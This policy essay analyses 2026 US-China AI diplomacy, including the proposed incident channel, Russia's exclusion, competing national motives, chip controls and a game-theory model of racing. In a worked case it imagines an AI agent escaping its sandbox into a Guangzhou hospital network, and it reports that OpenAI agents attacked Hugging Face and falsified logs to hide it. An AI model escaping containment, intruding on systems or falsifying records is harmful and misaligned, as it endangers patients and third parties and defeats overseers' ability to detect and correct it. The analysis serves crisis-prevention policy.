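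Bessent's description of the agreement also shifted, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and finally to a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version is much weaker, because a general who orders an offensive satisfies it even if drones then choose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders need clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. He wants the two sides to work through concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war.

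Trump made his own announcement on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, "the two of us". He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about the guardrails' content or timing. Trump also said that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", though the Chinese readout had again used "AI". At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in that article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

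### What the incident channel leaves open

Journalists are too generous when they compare the AI channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline had agreed equipment and terminals from its start in 1963, but the two governments involved in the AI channel have not published answers to three basic questions about it.

- What counts as an incident? Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the trigger was unclear. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.
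- Who answers? Bessent and He led the talks, but neither a finance ministry nor a vice premier for the economy runs a country's cyber defences.
- What does each side share? A warning that is detailed enough to help may also reveal how a model works or which software flaw it exploited.

Experts whom VOA interviewed after the September summit expected different events to trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce more warnings, sooner. Two suspicious governments would find Chan's easier to accept, but by the time the harm is established, the other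 side may already be preparing to retaliate.

#### A worked case

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent, and it gets out of its sandbox and enters a hospital network in Guangzhou. Some of the hospital's equipment stops working. Nobody ordered an attack, but the Chinese engineers who find the intrusion don't know that. The channel can help only if several things happen in order.

1. The developer has to notice. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its own incident report. By then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so the hospital could easily learn of the breach before the developer does.

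2. The developer has to tell its government. Under California's law it may have up to 15 days, and its report goes to the state, not to Washington. The hospital, if China classes it as critical infrastructure, has only an hour. Beijing could therefore be demanding an explanation before anyone in Washington knows what happened. Triolo says that both governments first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report.

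3. American officials have to decide whether to call. If the threshold is serious harm, they might wait to hear whether any patients were hurt. If it is unauthorised access by an agent, they can call at once.

4. The message has to help the hospital. It should contain the time of entry, the addresses and accounts the agent used, whether it copied anything, and whether the developer has stopped it. None of this requires the developer to hand over the model. The software flaw is harder, because the hospital needs to know about it to repair its systems, while American agencies may fear that Chinese hackers will use it elsewhere.

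5. Chinese officials need a reason to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either capital would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The warning is more believable if it arrives before China complains, contains details that help the defenders, and the intrusion then stops. Engineers who have spoken to each other before could check such details much faster than diplomats.

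6. Someone has to be able to pass the message upwards. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital, the second step could fail for a different reason, because China's reporting rules might not cover an escape that did no damage in China. Beijing would also have to be willing to share what it learned.

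Spying would make the fifth step harder for both governments. On 5 December the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala relayed American reports that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool that automates attacks to breach sensitive networks used by the FBI and the CIA. If the reports are right, this was AI misuse, but no government will use a hotline to report its own espionage. Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and the channel can realistically cover only the accidents. Even then, the suspected hacking will give American officials reason to doubt a Chinese call about an accident.

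### Russia's place in the talks

Russia is not part of the AI dialogue or the incident channel. It came closest to joining on 19 November, when Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Putin said Russia was ready to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance, according to *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026). Xi proposed crisis communication and prevention mechanisms among the three powers. These would deal with misjudgements and frictions in general, and AI accidents would be only one possible use.

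The leaders' joint declaration repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gives no date for it. Other subjects were UN reform, energy supplies and the International Criminal Court, and neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentions AI among them. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Putin conceded the declaration did not set ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply.

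The declaration does little to replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing wants Washington and Moscow to make large cuts before it accepts any limits. A three-way promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control would have required no cuts, so its absence from the published accounts is disappointing. China and the United States had already made that promise to each other, and Russia could have joined it.

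Leaving Russia out of the AI channel does less harm for now, because Russia builds no frontier models that could escape and require an explanation. But an escaped foreign model could still affect its armed forces and hospitals. If an American AI agent broke into a Russian military network during the war in Ukraine, the risk of misreading the incident would be at least as high as in the Chinese case, and the American and Russian governments have no channel designed for it. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reported that Putin wanted more three-way talks, where this risk could be raised.

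### Are the talks symbolic?

The year's summits give sceptics a good deal of evidence. The National Herald titled its report on the three leaders' meeting *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*. On AI, three Trump–Xi summits produced a dialogue, an undefined channel and a military promise that only one side had described. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this makes both sides wary of cooperating.

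Defenders of the talks expect less of them. Sam Bresnick of CSET says the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. McGuire himself accepts that dialogue could help the two governments understand the dangers and build some confidence. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

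The military record supports that argument. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and China refused, although a line existed. By 2026 contacts were more regular. The two militaries' crisis communication group met for the fourth time on 2–3 November in Washington, and naval officers discussed encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings do not guarantee that either side will answer a call in the next crisis, but officers who meet twice a year are more likely to know whom to call.

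As sceptics say, the governments had committed to very little by early December. The channel could still matter, because even in the Guangzhou case a single credible message could prevent retaliation for an attack nobody ordered. "Trust" is a slightly misleading word for what the channel needs. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963 because they, too, didn't trust each other.

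Requiring developers to report escaped AI agents to their own governments would be better evidence than another summit. Each country could impose this requirement on its own, and without it officials may have nothing to send each other. Named technical contacts and a joint exercise would also be convincing, and would require much less than a treaty. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

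Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Relations have soured a little since Shenzhen. On 30 November American officials warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused them of smearing China, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The two countries are also arguing over access to American chips. These disputes are a modest early test of the AI dialogue, since the Geneva talks of 2024 did not lead to a second round even though there was no new quarrel at the time.

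## Do the major powers share the same motives?

Many people claim that China, the United States and Russia develop AI for similar strategic reasons. Some mean only that all three governments want much the same things from AI, such as growth, military strength and independence from foreign suppliers. Others mean that the three are also competing for one prize, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that none of them can risk slowing down. People who argue for faster development often treat these as one claim, but two governments can want the same things without racing. If the three are in such a race, official warnings about loss of control will have little effect whenever acting on them would slow development.

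### Who says there is a race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that if the US restricted work on facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors made a similar case for military spending. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, said "it's either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI".

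AGI became the goal of the race after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. According to Transformer, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Politicians in both parties talk about competing with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China".

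Putin made the best-known Russian version of the claim in 2017 and partly withdrew it in November 2026. Chinese leaders rarely describe their own policy as a race to AGI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and concluded that the narrative comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a national security matter because it has both civilian and military uses. That helps explain why the claim spread, but the claim could still be true.

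### What each government wants

The table gives a document, decision or figure for each of five possible motives.

| Motive | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | AI Plus: 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 | AI Action Plan: "economic competitiveness" | 2024 strategy: company spending on AI to reach 850 billion roubles a year by 2030 |
| Military advantage | Xi, 2022: "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" | Hegseth's 2026 strategy: "AI-first" armed forces | Plan for a separate branch for unmanned systems, 2024 |
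| Political control at home | Generative AI measures: "core socialist values" | 2025 order: federal agencies to buy only "truth-seeking" models | 2026 law: "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" |
| Independence | Self-reliance leads the official headline on the 2025 Politburo session | $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, under a 2022 law | 2026 law: privileges for sovereign models |
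| Prestige | 2017 plan: the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030 | AI Action Plan: "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | Putin, 2026: Russian specialists are competitive, though others invest far more |

The claim that the major powers share the same motives to some degree holds up fairly well, because each power shows some sign of every motive. But the strength of each motive varies a good deal between them. For example, China's political rules are much stricter than the American order.

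The United States also seeks independence by paying for chip factories at home, but it wants other countries to depend on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Chinese and Russian officials want to avoid that dependence, so their goal conflicts with his. China also offers its open models and training to developing countries, which would then build on Chinese technology.

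Strategy documents list goals without ranking them, so decisions that sacrifice one goal for another are better evidence of a government's priorities. Washington has let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, although Trump says America must stay ahead. Russian officials dropped a proposed ban on foreign models after companies complained about the cost of the draft law. Beijing still makes developers pass political tests before they launch a chatbot. These decisions suggest that sales matter more in Washington than the talk of a race implies, that Moscow will give up some technological independence when it is too expensive, and that Beijing will accept some delay to keep political control.

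In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, an American institution that studies Asia, writes that China's regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A provincial governor with money to spend on AI therefore has good career reasons to put it into factories and start-ups, but little reason to finance a model that might reach AGI in ten years.

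### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one state's attempts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other state then arms too, which leaves both more exposed, even if neither wants conquest. This is the best argument for expecting governments with very different values to end up with similar motives.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why AI could make the dilemma unusually severe. Governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so each may misjudge the other's strength. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, even a lead of a few months could look decisive. The paper also argues that a race would increase the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

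Beijing has taken some steps consistent with this view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. According to Graylin and colleagues, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models, so the plan may be narrow, or officials may still be arguing about it.

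The three countries' strategies also resemble one another. China's plan came out in 2017, Trump's order on AI leadership in February 2019, and Russia's strategy in October 2019. All three called for more research, better access to data and computing power, and more trained people. But a national plan for almost any technology would include research, equipment and training, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of shared motives than it looks.

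### AGI first, or AI everywhere?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge is the best-known critic of the idea that the US and China are racing for global dominance. In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he wrote that this story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, yet almost everyone who promotes the strong form of the story is in the West. Many of them gain from it through investments or looser regulation. He believes there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

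Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. The country's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of heavy state investment in a Manhattan-type project.

Their main evidence is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The planners want uptake of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and they expect AI to be used throughout the economy and society by 2035. Transformer points out that the document mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's economic planners have compared AI to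 the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit a country when it uses them widely.

Transformer reads the Five-Year Plan's phrase about exploring paths to AGI as cautious and uncommitted. Matt Sheehan told the magazine that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

#### What Chinese developers say

China's company leaders are more ambitious than its government planners. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

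Graylin and colleagues found at the 2026 Shanghai conference that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. Graylin contrasts this with the idea of a conscious or godlike machine. The contrast is smaller than it seems, because OpenAI's charter also defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could do most human work would transform an economy or an army whether or not its builders thought it was conscious.

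Chinese researchers differ about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, both think that true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, spending on robots and factories would also be a way to pursue AGI, and the choice between AGI and industrial use would be less stark than the critics suggest.

So Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is better supported for the government than for the companies. The two may also be becoming less separate. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, and its valuation rests partly on expected long-term state support.

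#### How strong is the critique?

Some of the critical literature comes from a small group of writers. The Transformer article's author co-wrote the paper behind it with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the Rendall paper, also wrote *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where they too doubted that a race had begun. These works should not count as four independent findings, although anyone who reads Chinese can check what they claim about AI Plus.

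A government might race without saying so. Rendall and colleagues allow for this by writing that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". They argue that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This is a reasonable reply for now, since Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their best models, but it would be much weaker if Beijing stopped them.

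The American government has been divided about AGI, which also weakens the race version. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and Sacks defined victory as the spread of American products. Both governments put wide adoption first in 2025, so they may have been more alike than either the hawks or their critics assumed. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) attributes the story of a race to superintelligence to American technology magnates and their supporters in government.

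### Does wide use bring power?

A country interested mainly in adoption may still have strategic ambitions. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist behind ChinAI, argues that adoption is what changes the balance of power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that technologies matter only once they spread to the people who might use them.

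Ding thinks a country's rise depends on how widely new technologies spread through its economy, whereas most accounts of rising powers look at who dominates the newest industries. German chemists led the world in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because machine tools and basic chemical processes spread through its whole economy. Japanese companies led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses put computers to use more widely. In each case, Ding gives much of the credit to education that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

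If Ding is right, AI Plus could do more for Chinese power than rushing to build AGI. Chinese planners would then share the American motive but have chosen a different method. However, Ding told ChinaTalk that China spreads new technology much less well than most accounts imply, and he told The Wire China that the United States is better at it.

Four reviews in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, test the argument.

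- Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that the benefits may take decades to appear. Few politicians plan that far ahead.
- Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly. This could undermine Ding's theory, which depends on training many people to use the technology.
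- David Kang of the University of Southern California points out that China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the whole economy.
- Victor Seow of Harvard asks how a state knows that a technology has spread, and by whose measure.

Ding replied to Kang that national power depends on efficiency as well as size. China's economy is about 65 per cent as large as America's. Japan's reached 71 per cent in the early 1990s, with output per person at about 85 per cent of the American level, but still fell back.

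Seow's question applies directly to AI Plus. Its target of 70 per cent uptake means little until someone decides what counts as uptake. The total could include both a factory that has rebuilt its production around AI agents and a clerk who once opened an assistant on her phone. Local officials who have to meet the target will be tempted to count minimal use like the clerk's. Factory robots are easier to count. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but many of them repeat fixed movements and need little AI.

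### Money and computing power

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from spending. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it on data centres. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

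Chinese state money narrows the spending gap with American companies but does not close it. The Bank of China, a large state bank, promised 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, or 4 per cent of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

The gap in computing power is also large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the AI computing clusters in its data, and China had 15 per cent. Russia is much further behind. According to its revised strategy, companies spent 123 billion roubles on AI in 2022, about $1.8 billion at that year's exchange rate, and its supercomputing target for 2030 is far too low for developing frontier AI. Russia may share the motives of the other two, but it can't meaningfully take part in a race to AGI.

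China's low spending may mean that Beijing does not want to bet on AGI, or that it wants to but lacks the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make no sense for them to stake everything on computing power. On her account, China's strategy fits its circumstances, so it could change if they do.

### What the chip controls show

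The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. President Biden's officials hoped to slow China's progress, partly because they feared the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. In January 2025 they added a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, which Trump's government withdrew in May. Trump's government also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 under certain conditions.

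Rendall and colleagues take this repeated loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Even with permission to sell, Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 forecast, HotHardware reported. Members of Congress have meanwhile tried to write tighter controls into law through the AI OVERWATCH Act. In November, just after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the two countries' improved relations.

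The controls have made AI development harder in China. Chinese practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the best international ones. Many developers therefore still train their strongest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad, and engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking as many as 8,192 of them into one system. Graylin concludes that the controls work in a narrow sense, but that Chinese companies have adapted so well that tightening the controls further would achieve less.

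Several Chinese laboratories also told Graylin that a shortage of computing power leaves them less for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a developer that has to choose between training its next model and testing its current one could well skimp on the tests.

American pressure has strengthened at least one Chinese motive, the desire for technological independence. After Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", as Loke recounts in Graylin and colleagues. China already wanted its own chips, but each new restriction made independence more urgent. This is an example of the security dilemma, and it means that some of the similarity between the two countries results from how they have treated each other.

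A larger supply of chips may eventually show why Chinese spending is low. According to congressional projections, China will produce chips equal to the H200 in 2028. If Beijing then uses its computing power for a few very large training runs, scarcity was the main reason it hadn't done so earlier. If it keeps spreading the chips among factories, hospitals and local governments, the critics will have been right about its priorities.

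### Why similar motives need not force a race

Suppose two governments have the same motives. Each can race, which means building stronger AI as fast as possible, or restrain itself, which means holding models back until they pass safety tests. The numbers below are invented and show how much one government values each outcome. The other government's values are the same.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
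|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

In this game, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Rendall and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study that applies the idea to AGI.

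Now suppose the governments learn that a hurried project might escape control. Racing alone could still bring a great advantage but could also end in disaster, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 while the other payoffs stay the same. Each government's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is better if the other side restrains itself (3 against 2.5), but racing is still better if the other side races (2 against 1).

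Call the probability that the other side restrains itself *p*. The average payoffs are:

- for restraint, 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- for racing, 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Restraint is better when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, which means *p* must be greater than two thirds. Compared with racing, restraint gains 0.5 if the other side also holds back and loses 1 if the other side races. Because the loss is twice the gain, the other side must be more than twice as likely to hold back as to race.

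The governments want the same things in both versions, but their view of how dangerous racing is has changed, and much now depends on whether each believes the other will hold back. An agreement on tests, or a channel for officials to report accidents honestly, could raise *p*, while declarations that one country must dominate lower it. Transformer reported that one Chinese participant at the 2025 Shanghai conference said the AI Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

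The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it lowers only the payoff for racing alone, when two hurried projects could also cause an accident. If the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1.5, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* is above one half. If it falls below 1, restraint is always better. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the related argument that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race, above all the belief that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous.

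Besides the risk of accidents, the prospect of only a temporary lead could make racing alone less attractive. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that others quickly copy AI knowledge, so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. They also argue that the race has no finish line, because dangerous military capabilities would keep accumulating after any breakthrough.

#### Where the example is too hopeful

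The example leaves out other developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. If ten developers could each cause a disaster, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of showing restraint, the chance that all ten would show it is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Two trustworthy governments would therefore not be enough unless they could also control their own companies.

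Verification is also hard, because a government can claim to be holding back while a laboratory secretly trains a stronger model. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and explores alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

Some people also think that racing makes the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety at the critical moment. In the example, this would mean that a careful leader avoids the accident and keeps the payoff of 4. His argument works only if the leader does slow down and its rival doesn't attack first or catch up. Rendall and colleagues answer that Trump's government has shown little concern about whether superintelligence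 would be aligned.

Companies, at least, can slow down despite competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although it had rivals in both countries. This is evidence against the belief that competition always leaves no choice, though it doesn't prove that a government would do the same.

### Motive, imitation or a bid for money?

People can make similar statements because they want the same thing, because they have copied each other, or because they want a bigger budget. The last motive is easiest to document in the United States. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI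 needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Chinese and Russian officials have similar temptations. A Chinese city can describe an ordinary software park as part of AI Plus, and a Russian bank with its own language model gains when the state decides foreign ones are dangerous. Journalists and Congress can expose an American sales pitch more easily, so there may be more American examples partly because outsiders can see more of what happens there.

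If officials in one country adopt a goal soon after a rival publishes it, and had shown no interest before, they probably copied it. Chinese concern about foreign chips predates the AI controls by years, so it was not copied from Washington. The rush of national AI strategies between 2017 and 2019 looks much more like imitation. But copied goals can become real once ministries have the staff and money to pursue them, which is why Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story of an AI race could become self-fulfilling.

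The best evidence of a government's motive is a decision that requires a sacrifice and can't be explained by budget concerns or a wish to please an audience. China could provide such evidence by taking scarce chips from profitable companies for a central AGI project, or by forbidding DeepSeek to publish a model that would have won users around the world. Washington could show that it puts the race first by keeping its strongest chips from China for years despite Nvidia's lost sales. For Russia, the test will be whether ministries still insist on sovereign models when a Chinese one is cheaper and works better.
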